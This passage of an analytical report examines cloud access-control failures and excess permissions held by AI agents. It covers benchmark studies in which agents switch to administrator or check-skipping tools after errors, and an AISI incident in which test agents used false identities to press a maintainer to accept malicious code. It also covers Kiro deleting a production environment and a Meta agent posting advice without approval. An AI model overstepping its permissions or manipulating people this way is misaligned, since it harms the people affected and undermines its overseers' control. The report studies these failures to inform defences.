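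If all 10¹⁵ samples agreed and were a random selection of requests, we could be 95% confident that the engines disagree on fewer than about 3 requests in 10¹⁵. At AWS's volume, that still allows one disagreement every four days. An attacker, or an agent that tries many unusual requests, might also encounter rare cases more often than ordinary traffic does. The proof covers rare requests as fully as common ones, but only with respect to the specification.

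AWS took a different approach with Cedar, a language for writing access policies that developers can use in their own applications. According to *Cedar*, the developers prove safety and security properties of a model of the engine, written in Dafny. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which is linked to the proofs only by millions of automatic tests that check whether it agrees with the model. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) reports that this method found dozens of bugs in both the model and the implementation. These findings are a good reason to use the method, and they show that even capable developers make such mistakes in access-control software when nothing checks their work.

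Neither project would have prevented the failures described above. They would have happened even with a perfect engine, because the engine was either sent the wrong query or never queried.

| Failure | What a perfect policy engine would have had to work with |
|---|---|
| Entra ID | A request that appeared to come from an administrator |
| Stolen signing key | A request that appeared to come from the owner of the mailbox |
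| AgentCore toolkit | A bucket's name, with no check on who owned it |
| Revoked AWS credential | The policies as they stood a few seconds earlier |
| DSEWiki | An edit on a site where anyone may edit |

These five cases illustrate different mechanisms, so they can't show that faults in policy evaluation are rare. They do show how much of the path lies outside a proof about *E*. Another part of the provider's software issues and checks tokens, and it tells the engine who is asking. Each service must then describe the request correctly, call the engine and obey the answer. Slides on Cedar by AWS (2024) illustrate this with a small task-list application, whose own code has to ask for a decision. A function for deleting a list might look like this:

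```python
def delete_list(request):
    if not is_authorized(request):
        return "AccessDenied"
    database.delete(request.list_id)
```

If a programmer forgets the two middle lines, the function still works, and it deletes the list for anyone who asks. The same would happen if `is_authorized` checked one list and the last line deleted another. AWS has hundreds of services, each with many operations where its developers have to get this right.

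The proof also doesn't cover the customer's policy. A verified engine will allow everything that `s3:*` permits, including deletions the deployer never meant to grant. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of how AWS's policy types interact and a tool that uses it to analyse them together. Such a tool can work out what a set of policies allows, but the deployer still has to specify what the agent should be able to do.

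## How often do access-control faults end in a breach?

As far as anyone knows, many of the faults described so far never hurt a customer. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the Entra ID flaw, and AWS says nobody used the file access it had mistakenly given its support role. A fault like this is an exposure, which causes harm only if somebody uses it. Exposures are far more common than harm, but nobody can calculate the ratio from the published reports.

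### Why the ratio is unknown

An excess permission causes a loss only if an outsider takes over the identity that holds it or the identity's rightful user makes a mistake. Even then, the permission must lead to something worth stealing or easy to break. These conditions seldom coincide, so faults accumulate. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations in the cloud accounts of companies' outside suppliers. If intruders usually found such faults within days, few would last that long.

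The chance that a fault leads to a breach in a given year is

P(breach | fault) = P(fault | breach) × P(breach) / P(fault)

Configuration studies, such as those by Datadog and by Yeboah-Duako and Datta, estimate P(fault), the share of organisations or applications with a given fault. Incident reports give only a rough substitute for P(fault | breach), because they record the fault that let the intruder in but usually leave out other faults present at the time. They also cover only breaches, so they don't give P(breach), the share of all organisations that suffer one.

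The risk from a misconfiguration depends heavily on the missing number, the share of organisations that suffer a breach each year. Suppose half of all organisations have some misconfiguration and 21% of breaches begin with one. An organisation with a misconfiguration then has a 0.42% chance each year of a breach that starts there if 1% of all organisations are breached annually, and a 4.2% chance if 10% are.

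Even the right ratio would not show that the fault raised the risk of a breach. Excess permissions are so common that many organisations with a breach would have them even if they made no difference. To measure their effect, a researcher would have to compare those organisations with similar ones that had no breach, which incident reports don't cover.

### What the incident reports count

In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), 44.5% of cloud incidents began with a software vulnerability, 27.2% with weak or missing credentials, 21% with misconfiguration and 4.9% with exposed interfaces. The vulnerabilities were in software that customers or their suppliers had installed, and Google says that none of these incidents involved a breach of its core infrastructure. The data cover the second half of 2025, not the first half of 2026 as Datadog states.

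Google warns that the data are a subset of what it observed and may not represent all customers. It doesn't give the number of incidents, but producing exactly these percentages takes at least 81. For the first half of 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributes 47.1% of incidents to credentials, 29.4% to misconfiguration and 2.9% to software, which takes at least 34 incidents.

Google suggests that its secure defaults may have closed the easier routes and pushed attackers towards software flaws. The figures are weak evidence for that, because a surge in software attacks lowers the share of every other cause. If the samples really were 34 and 81 incidents, those that began with a misconfiguration rose from 10 to 17 while their share fell.

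Google's report also includes very different figures from Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns. Mandiant investigated intrusions into major clouds and into software that companies rent online, such as the customer database Salesforce. Only 2% began with a software vulnerability, 21% with stolen credentials and 7% with a misconfiguration. Mandiant attributes 83% to identity problems, a broad category that includes phishing, malicious insiders and compromised suppliers.

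The gap between 44.5% and 2% probably comes from differences between the samples. Google's figures include attacks by opportunists who install cryptocurrency miners on unpatched servers. Mandiant sees cases serious enough for a company to call in investigators, and many of them involve hosted software, where the customer has no server to patch. Mandiant's cases are closer to the situation of an agent that works through a provider's APIs.

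Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, covering all kinds of systems. It has no category for misconfiguration. If a company accidentally publishes a key in a code repository and an intruder uses it, Mandiant counts the case under stolen credentials. Mandiant counts a case as an exploit only if the vulnerability has a CVE identifier, and many flaws in cloud services have never received one. A break-in through an enforcement flaw could therefore be counted under "other".

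Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) has by far the largest sample, with more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 from almost a hundred contributors. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if it has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so the PocketOS deletion would not qualify. The report's chart of how intruders got in leaves out breaches caused by errors, which include misconfiguration. Errors of every kind, including emails sent to the wrong person, account for about 8% of breaches.

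| Sample | Software exploit | Credentials | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, customers' systems, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% (weak or missing) | 21% |
| Mandiant's cloud cases in the same report | 2% | 21% (stolen) | 7% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases, all of 2025 | 6% | 16% (stolen) | No category |
| Mandiant, all cases, 2025 | 32% | 9% (stolen) | No category |
| Verizon, about 20,000 breaches | 31% | 13% (abused) | Not in the chart |

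The credentials column counts both missing passwords, which are faults in the customer's setup, and stolen passwords, which may have been strong. The categories can also change from year to year. Verizon's share for credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but it would have been 16% if Verizon had not started counting pretexting (using a false story to persuade a victim to do something) as a separate way in.

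All these figures are also old. Datadog found that the median cloud workload had 4 serious software vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November, after AI models had become good at finding them. Software exploits may well account for a larger share of this year's breaches.

### Getting in and getting far

Excess permissions rarely appear in charts of how intruders got in, because their main effect comes later. The expected loss from intrusions is roughly

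P(entry) × average loss after entry

A stolen password or an unpatched server affects whether an intruder gets in. Permissions mostly affect how much damage follows, since they determine what the intruder can do with the identity it has taken over. A company could remove every excess permission and lose far less in a breach, even if its place in a chart of how intruders get in stayed the same.

Verizon comes closest to measuring this second stage. Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of the breaches in its chart and occurred at some point in 39%, so in 26% of the breaches intruders got in some other way and used credentials afterwards. Verizon doesn't say how often those credentials gave more access than their owners needed.

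A chart of entry routes leaves out how intruders gain further access once inside, as one of Google Cloud's cases shows. In August 2025, somebody hid malicious code in Nx, a popular set of developer tools. When an employee's code editor updated its Nx plugin, the malicious code stole the employee's GitHub token. An intruder used the token to explore the company's repositories and extract a service account's credentials, then used those to obtain temporary AWS credentials for the role that deployed the company's software.

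That role had permission to create other roles. The intruder created one with full administrator access, copied files from S3, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private repositories public. The intruder went from the stolen token to full control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours.

A chart of how intruders got in would presumably list this breach as a supply-chain compromise, without mentioning the deployment role. But if that role had not had permission to create other roles, the intruder would have had much more trouble getting beyond the access it already had. The intruder controlled the pipeline and could request new credentials, even though the company used the keyless authentication that Datadog recommends and so had no long-lived AWS key to steal.

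### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied personal details of about 106 million people from the US bank Capital One, which stored the data on AWS. Most of it came from credit card applications, so it included many people who had never been customers.

Thompson wrote a program that scanned AWS for badly configured servers. She found a Capital One web application firewall (a program that filters requests to a website) that forwarded outsiders' requests to addresses inside the bank's network. One of these addresses was AWS's instance metadata service, which gives software on a server the temporary credentials for that server's role. The service returned the credentials because the forwarded request came from the firewall's own server.

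According to the FBI's criminal complaint, Thompson used them to list the bank's more than 700 storage folders or buckets, and then to copy data from those the role could read. The bank had encrypted the data but acknowledged that her access also let her decrypt it.

| Link in the chain | Kind of failure | Control that would have limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall passed on outsiders' requests | A deployer's error, but not in granting permissions | Refuse requests for internal addresses |
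| The metadata service handed over the role's credentials | Provider default | Require more than a simple request |
| The role could list and read the bank's customer data | Deployer granted too much | Allow the firewall only its own files |
| The role's access extended to decrypting the data | Deployer granted too much | Reserve decryption for programs that need the data |
| The credentials worked from outside the bank's network | Deployer granted too much | Accept requests only from known networks |

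The bank was responsible for most of the chain, but the metadata service is harder to judge. AWS is at fault if the test is whether the provider offered a narrower option that would still have done the job. In March 2019 the bank could have blocked the service, but the firewall would then have lost its own credentials. That November, AWS introduced a stricter version that requires software to first get a session token, using a type of request that an outsider usually can't make through a misconfigured firewall.

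AWS checked each request against the role's policy and correctly allowed it, so the breach required no flaw in enforcement. With a narrower role, Thompson could have got in the same way but found little beyond the firewall's own files. A chart of how attackers got in would show a misconfiguration whether the role was broad or narrow.

One control did work. Capital One had replaced most Social Security numbers with substitutes that could be reversed only with separate keys, and those keys were out of the role's reach. Thompson got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, although some 100 million of the people affected were in the United States. (About a million Canadian social insurance numbers had less protection.)

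A policy condition limiting the credentials to trusted networks would also have helped, because Thompson used them from outside. Datadog found that 55% of organisations on AWS had such a condition in at least one policy, up from 40% in 2025. Only 2.3% had one in an organisation-wide service control policy.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is a chat tool for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce so it could pass on potential buyers' details. Each approved the connection through OAuth, and Drift kept the resulting tokens.

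Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, then reached Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Salesloft's public summary does not explain how the intruder got into GitHub or moved from there to AWS, so outsiders can't tell what kind of failure allowed the breach. If an identity with access to Drift's servers could read the tokens without needing to, Salesloft had given it too much access. Storing each customer's tokens separately, under different keys, could have kept one theft from exposing every account.

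From 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export data in bulk from customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine. Customers had often given Drift too much access. An app with Salesforce's general API scope can reach whatever the user who approved it can, so a customer who connected Drift from an administrator's account gave it far more access than a chat tool needs. A separate account with access only to sales contacts would have limited the loss. Salesforce offered that option, so the customer was responsible for the excess access.

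The intruder then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services. People often paste credentials into support requests, and many companies keep those requests in Salesforce. Customers who left credentials there had again granted too much access. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them all. Mandiant found that the same intruder also downloaded victims' code repositories and searched them for more keys.

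Google said it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected by the theft of Drift tokens from Salesloft. Somebody tried a stolen token on the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity company, but Salesforce refused it because Okta accepted that token only from approved network addresses. Okta was exposed to the same theft as the other organisations, so this is unusually good evidence that the control works.

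The case also shows how much breach statistics depend on what counts as one breach. An intrusion at one vendor could count as one breach or as 700, and 700 would be about 3% of Verizon's sample. Verizon says it has become better at collecting data in bulk from large public campaigns. It also reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, and some of that share may come from a few vendors with very many customers.

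### What postmortems leave out

Investigators can study an intrusion only if somebody notices it. According to Mandiant, organisations first detected the malicious activity themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations. In the rest, they heard about it from someone else, such as the police, a security company or the intruder. Capital One learned of the theft of its data in July 2019, almost four months after it happened, from a stranger who had seen the data online and sent an email.

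Postmortems probably underrepresent cases in which an excess permission let someone read data and leave. A company will investigate a missing disk or a ransom note, but it may never learn that someone read its files. Google Cloud reports that in 45% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025, the intruders stole data without immediately demanding money. Some intruders in these cases had gone unnoticed for 18 months or more. Verizon adds that a culture of secrecy often keeps details out of the cases it does receive.

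Whoever writes a postmortem usually also has an interest in where the blame falls. Capital One stressed that the weakness was not specific to the cloud. AWS told Senator Ron Wyden that the cause was a misconfigured firewall, made worse by permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked regulators to investigate Amazon over the metadata service. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. Each account is accurate but incomplete, and a reader who had only one would probably blame the wrong party for at least one of the failures behind the breach.

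In the Drift case, Salesforce emphasised that its platform had no vulnerability. This is consistent with the known facts, but it draws attention away from how much access Salesforce lets an app's token grant. Google owns Mandiant and sells security products, and attackers used Drift tokens to open a few Google customers' email accounts. Google's report pairs most of its general advice with a Google product that would help.

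When a breach results from a long chain of failures, it is easy to blame whichever one is convenient. At Capital One, repairing almost any one of the five links would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss, so a firewall vendor, an encryption company and a seller of permission tools could each truthfully say that its product would have helped. Adding up such claims over many breaches could easily attribute more than 100% of the losses. It is better to compare organisations that faced the same attack with different controls, as Okta and Cloudflare did. Such comparisons are rare because companies seldom publish accounts of failed attacks.

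## What changes when an AI agent holds the excess permission?

Most excess permissions never cause a loss, partly because the people who hold them don't use them. An employee who can delete a production database may not know it, has no reason to find out, and would expect to lose her job if she tried to delete it. Agents are arguably more worrying because these restraints are weak or absent in a program that works out its own way to finish a task.

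Over a given period, the expected loss from an excess permission is roughly

(opportunities to use it) × P(use at each opportunity) × (average loss per use)

An agent could raise all three. It works fast and can run many tasks a day, which creates more opportunities. When its first approach fails, it looks for another, and a permission that nobody has used for years may provide one. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in an unrelated file, and OpenAI's agents discovered that they could edit a wiki with requests that should only have read it. An agent may also do more damage per use, because it often doesn't know things that the people who run the system know, such as which of two similar databases holds the customers' data.

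Parkinson and colleagues add that an agent usually can't see how much authority it is using, because the part that plans its actions gets a list of tools with little or no indication of how powerful each one is. Earlier researchers designed schemes that gave employees a budget for risky access. These relied on self-interest, since anyone who used up the budget quickly could expect an audit. An agent doesn't fear an audit, so Parkinson and colleagues conclude that software outside the agent has to enforce any such budget.

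Other differences may make an agent less likely than a person to misuse excess permission. An agent has no neighbours whose medical records it might look up out of curiosity. It can also weigh the downsides of every action without tiring, provided somebody tells it what they are. We need evidence to determine whether the effects that reduce misuse are larger than those that increase it.

### Six models out of eleven

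In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool than they need. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as healthcare, databases and cloud infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools. Three are standard tools, and the other three do the same job in a riskier way, by using an administrator's authority, affecting more users or systems, making lasting changes, skipping safety checks or exposing more data. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task by itself, so the agent never needs a risky one.

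The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The risky tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count its choice as over-privileged if it uses a risky tool before trying all three standard ones.

In one scenario, a user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small model, to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called the tool that academic advisers use and got an error with an instruction to retry. Instead, it called an administrator's tool, which skipped all the enrolment rules, and told the user that the student had a place. Nothing went wrong, because the student had passed the prerequisites. An over-privileged choice doesn't cause damage by itself, but it removes the checks that would have caught a mistake.

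Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. In October, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models, seven of them from the original study. This later study also recorded whether the agent used a risky tool at any point in the five turns, and whether it finished the task without one.

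| Model | Over-privileged, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged, Parkinson and colleagues | Used any risky tool | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
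| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |

(The overall rates for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM come from adding up Yang and colleagues' results for each type of risk.)

The figure of six in 11 is fragile. Parkinson and colleagues retested four of the six models, and two, Llama and DeepSeek, came out well below 30%. Llama's result is the least trustworthy, because the model often called a nonexistent tool after an error. The figure also depends on which 11 models Yang and colleagues picked. Two of the six are small models with about 8 billion parameters, which a company would be less likely to trust with its production systems. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic stayed below 10%.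 Even the October study used GPT-5.2, although OpenAI had more capable models by July.

In another respect, the headline result understates the problem. The definition of an over-privileged choice excludes cases where an agent tries each standard tool once and then uses a risky one, even though a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in only 18% of scenarios by that definition, but it eventually used a risky tool in 87%. Five of the eight models in the October study eventually used a risky tool in most scenarios.

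### Errors lead agents to the risky tool

Agents seldom choose the powerful tool first. In the October study, the share of scenarios in which the first call went to a risky tool ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 12.9% for Llama. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used a risky tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With the errors, both models made over-privileged choices in more than half of scenarios. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern in the original study. Of its 53 over-privileged choices, 5 came before it had tried any standard tool, 13 after one and 35 after two.

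This is good evidence that when an agent meets an obstacle, it will start using permissions it had left alone. So a deployer who watches an agent only while its tools work will see little of this behaviour.

The setup probably exaggerates how often agents would make over-privileged choices in practice. In the benchmark, every standard tool fails the first time and no risky tool ever fails, so escalating always works. Real services fail less often, and real administrator tools sometimes fail too. But even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 1.5% carries out 100 independent tasks in which the tools fail as they do in the benchmark, the chance of at least one over-privileged choice is 78% (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰).

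Neither study tested people on the same scenarios. An engineer with a deadline might well open the administrator's console after three error messages, and nobody has measured how often this happens. The results show that agents use excess permissions without needing them. They don't show that agents do so more readily than the employees they assist.

Yang and colleagues found that most models were much more likely to use a tool that skipped safety checks or had an administrator's authority than one that affected more users or systems. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 87% for skipping checks and 37% for affecting more users or systems. Their explanation is that administrator access or a way to skip validation looks like a solution when something has just failed, whereas affecting more users does not. If this holds outside the benchmark, a deployer with limited time should start by removing permissions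 that override controls. The pattern is weaker in the most restrained models. The excess tools that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used most often were those that made lasting changes when temporary ones would have been enough.

### Does it help to tell the agent?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not seem to help. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a type of safety training. Both became far more likely to refuse harmful tasks, but one model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is unsurprising, since a request to enroll a student is not harmful and gives the model no reason to refuse.

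Instructions work better. Parkinson and colleagues told the agents to use the least powerful tool that could do the task, and to retry at the same level before trying a more powerful one. In some runs they labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Qwen3.5-397B chose an over-privileged tool in 38.4% of scenarios with neither the labels nor the instruction, 19.1% with the labels alone, 9.9% with the instruction alone and 2.9% with both.

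Much of the improvement from labels was only a delay in using risky tools. With labels but no instruction, the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B made over-privileged choices fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share in which it tried every standard tool once and then used a risky one rose by 15.1 points. With both labels and the instruction, it still used a risky tool at some point in 39% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 came closest to eliminating the behaviour, making no over-privileged choices and using a risky tool at some point in 2.4% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

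An agent that avoids risky tools may also complete fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a risky tool because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, and it completed only 20% of the tasks. A deployer may be tempted to choose an agent that completes more, but several of the models that completed the most tasks in this benchmark did so with permissions they did not need.

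Yang and colleagues also trained models to prefer less powerful tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the gain could be smaller on real systems.

### Nineteen actions that nobody authorised

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported an incident that affected people outside the test. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave agents based on seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran 122 attempts. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

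In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody's vigilance.

AISI had placed the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and none tried to escape or to attack those systems. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually does to measure the most a model can do. It had also deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download software for the task, but that access let them do practically anything that an anonymous member of the public can do online, including opening accounts and writing to strangers.

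AISI had given earlier models similar access and judged the risk acceptable. It now says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. This is the most direct evidence that an excess permission can become more dangerous without changing, and differences between the models in the July exercise also support this conclusion.

| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unauthorised actions | Actions |
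|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are not reliable rates for each model, because the attempts were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and messages that an earlier one had left on GitHub. AISI also accidentally made the task harder. In a number of attempts, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. As in ToolPrivBench, an obstacle came before the overreach, but AISI says the obstacle does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

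It is also unclear what the agents thought was real. AISI calls the evidence so far mixed, and some of the agents may have believed that the people they wrote to were part of the test. This makes little difference to a deployer, because an agent that mistakes production for a test can do as much damage as one that knows it is in production. PocketOS's agent apparently made this kind of mistake.

Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the network open and turned off the filters. That is a fair criticism of the setup, but AISI's own staff did not anticipate how far the agents would go. AISI had not specifically told the agents to keep away from outsiders or to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed those instructions.

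Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something outside its task. He contrasts it with the July intrusion into Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. The two failures need different remedies. A stronger sandbox would not have helped at AISI, where the excess access was part of the design. AISI already restricted the network in its other evaluations and is now adding such restrictions to its simulated networks.

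### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

In AISI's tests, the deployer accepted responsibility for the access it had given. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about who or what was responsible for a December 2025 outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AWS engineers had let the AI coding tool Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

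Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only one service in one of AWS's 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. No customer enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

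They also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times reported that another Amazon agent had been involved in an earlier disruption, and Amazon called the claim that this disruption affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire covered the dispute, a spokesperson said the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore denied that AWS had a second outage but did not deny that a second incident had occurred.

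The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Amazon attributes it to a role broad enough to allow the deletion, and the Financial Times to Kiro's choice of deletion as the repair. AWS would have refused Kiro's request under a narrower role. If Kiro had chosen a different repair, the role would have stayed too broad and probably nobody would have noticed.

Both accounts also leave things out. Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and does not say what Kiro did or what happened to the request for authorisation. Either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask, and these call for different remedies. Approval is a weak safeguard if people give it routinely, and Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. The Financial Times's sources are anonymous, and their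 account, as other outlets relay it, does not explain what Kiro was trying to fix or how the engineer's role became so broad.

### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon argues that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It told the Financial Times that AI tools were involved by coincidence and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

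This is correct as a statement about permissions, since a script or an engineer using the same role could have deleted the environment too. It is also useful advice, because a deployer can narrow a role in an afternoon but can do little about how a model chooses its actions.

But the argument covers only whether the deletion could happen, and the loss also depends on how likely it was. A conventional script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it. An engineer might delete one by accident, or might consider it and decide against it because customers depend on the system. An agent can decide by itself that deletion is a reasonable way to fix a fault, and carry it out within seconds. A broad role is much less dangerous when it is given to a script that never deletes anything than to an agent that might. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would need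 to compare how often engineers doing similar work cause outages with and without such tools. It has not published such figures.

AWS built the access-control system and employs many of the people who understand it best, yet one of its engineers still had a broader role than expected. If that can happen to anybody, Amazon's customers should assume that their own agents' roles are too broad and care a great deal about what the agents do with them.

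After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder suggests that this casts some doubt on the claim of simple user error. The change is weak evidence against that claim, since companies often introduce peer review after purely human mistakes. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to access by an agent.

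Amazon made the same defence in March, after further incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems had allowed to have too broad an impact. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Either way, outsiders rely on companies that also sell agents for information about how often agents contribute to outages.

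### When a person acts on the agent's advice

An agent can also cause trouble through permissions that only other people hold. In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report.

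The colleague followed the advice. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, this set off a chain of events that gave some engineers about two hours of access to systems they had no permission to see. Meta's report mentioned other causes without specifying them. A source said there was no evidence that anybody had used the access or made the data public. Futurism reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

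Meta's defence resembles Amazon's. Meta said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response" and that the colleague knew the answer came from a bot and should have checked it. It also said nobody had mishandled user data, which is consistent with The Information's report that employees could see data they should not have seen.

The colleague could have received equally bad advice from another person, so Meta's defence is stronger than Amazon's on this point, because a person had to act on the agent's advice before anything changed. But the agent's one unauthorised act was posting a message, which looked like a trivial permission, and no review of the agent's role would have flagged it as a way to widen access to sensitive systems. The agent's effective authority included whatever it could lead someone with more access to do, just as it would with a more privileged program. AISI's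 agents also tried to use people this way, but failed because the maintainer was suspicious of a stranger. Meta's employee had less reason to be suspicious of a tool the company provided.

A deployer can limit this route by restricting the people instead of the agent. If widening access to sensitive data had required a second approval, two employees would have had to accept the bad advice, whatever its source.

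### What surveys of overreach measure

Surveys suggest that incidents like these are common, but their wording makes it hard to tell how common. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Three in four said their organisation had experienced at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported each of three kinds of incident: an agent connecting to a system without security approval, an agent getting into data it should not have seen, and an agent starting an action nobody had approved.

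The 75% includes warning signs, so it is not a rate of harm. The three more specific answers may overlap among organisations, so the share that gave at least one of them could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Even these answers don't show whether an agent used a permission it already had or found a way round a control. An agent that "connected to a system without security approval" may have done so because an employee set up the connection without asking.

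Respondents can also report only what they have noticed. While 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. An organisation with poor records may report no overreach because it cannot detect it. As with the studies of excess permissions, we can infer little about a single agent from a percentage of organisations.

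The article's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software for restricting which systems can communicate and so has an interest in the conclusion that agents need outside limits. Cyera has a similar interest in its *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases show that Kiro and PocketOS were not isolated, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents did similar work without incident.

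The survey's most useful answers may be those about the organisations' own practices, which respondents are better placed to know. Some 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least popular answer. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies find it hard to define a new agent's limits and don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. He said they plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, but rarely do.

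## Which further layers hold when the provider's access control fails?

If companies rarely tighten an agent's access once it is working, something else has to limit the harm when the agent misuses that access. The usual approach is defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that a loss happens only if all of them fail. This works well only if the layers fail independently. For example, a single mistake can defeat two policies if the same administrator wrote them and the same software enforces them.

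### Why similar layers add little

If two layers each fail 10% of the times they are needed, and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But an administrator who confuses the production database with the test database may misconfigure both the agent's role and the deny policy behind it, which would be a common-cause failure like the Entra ID flaw. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several items.

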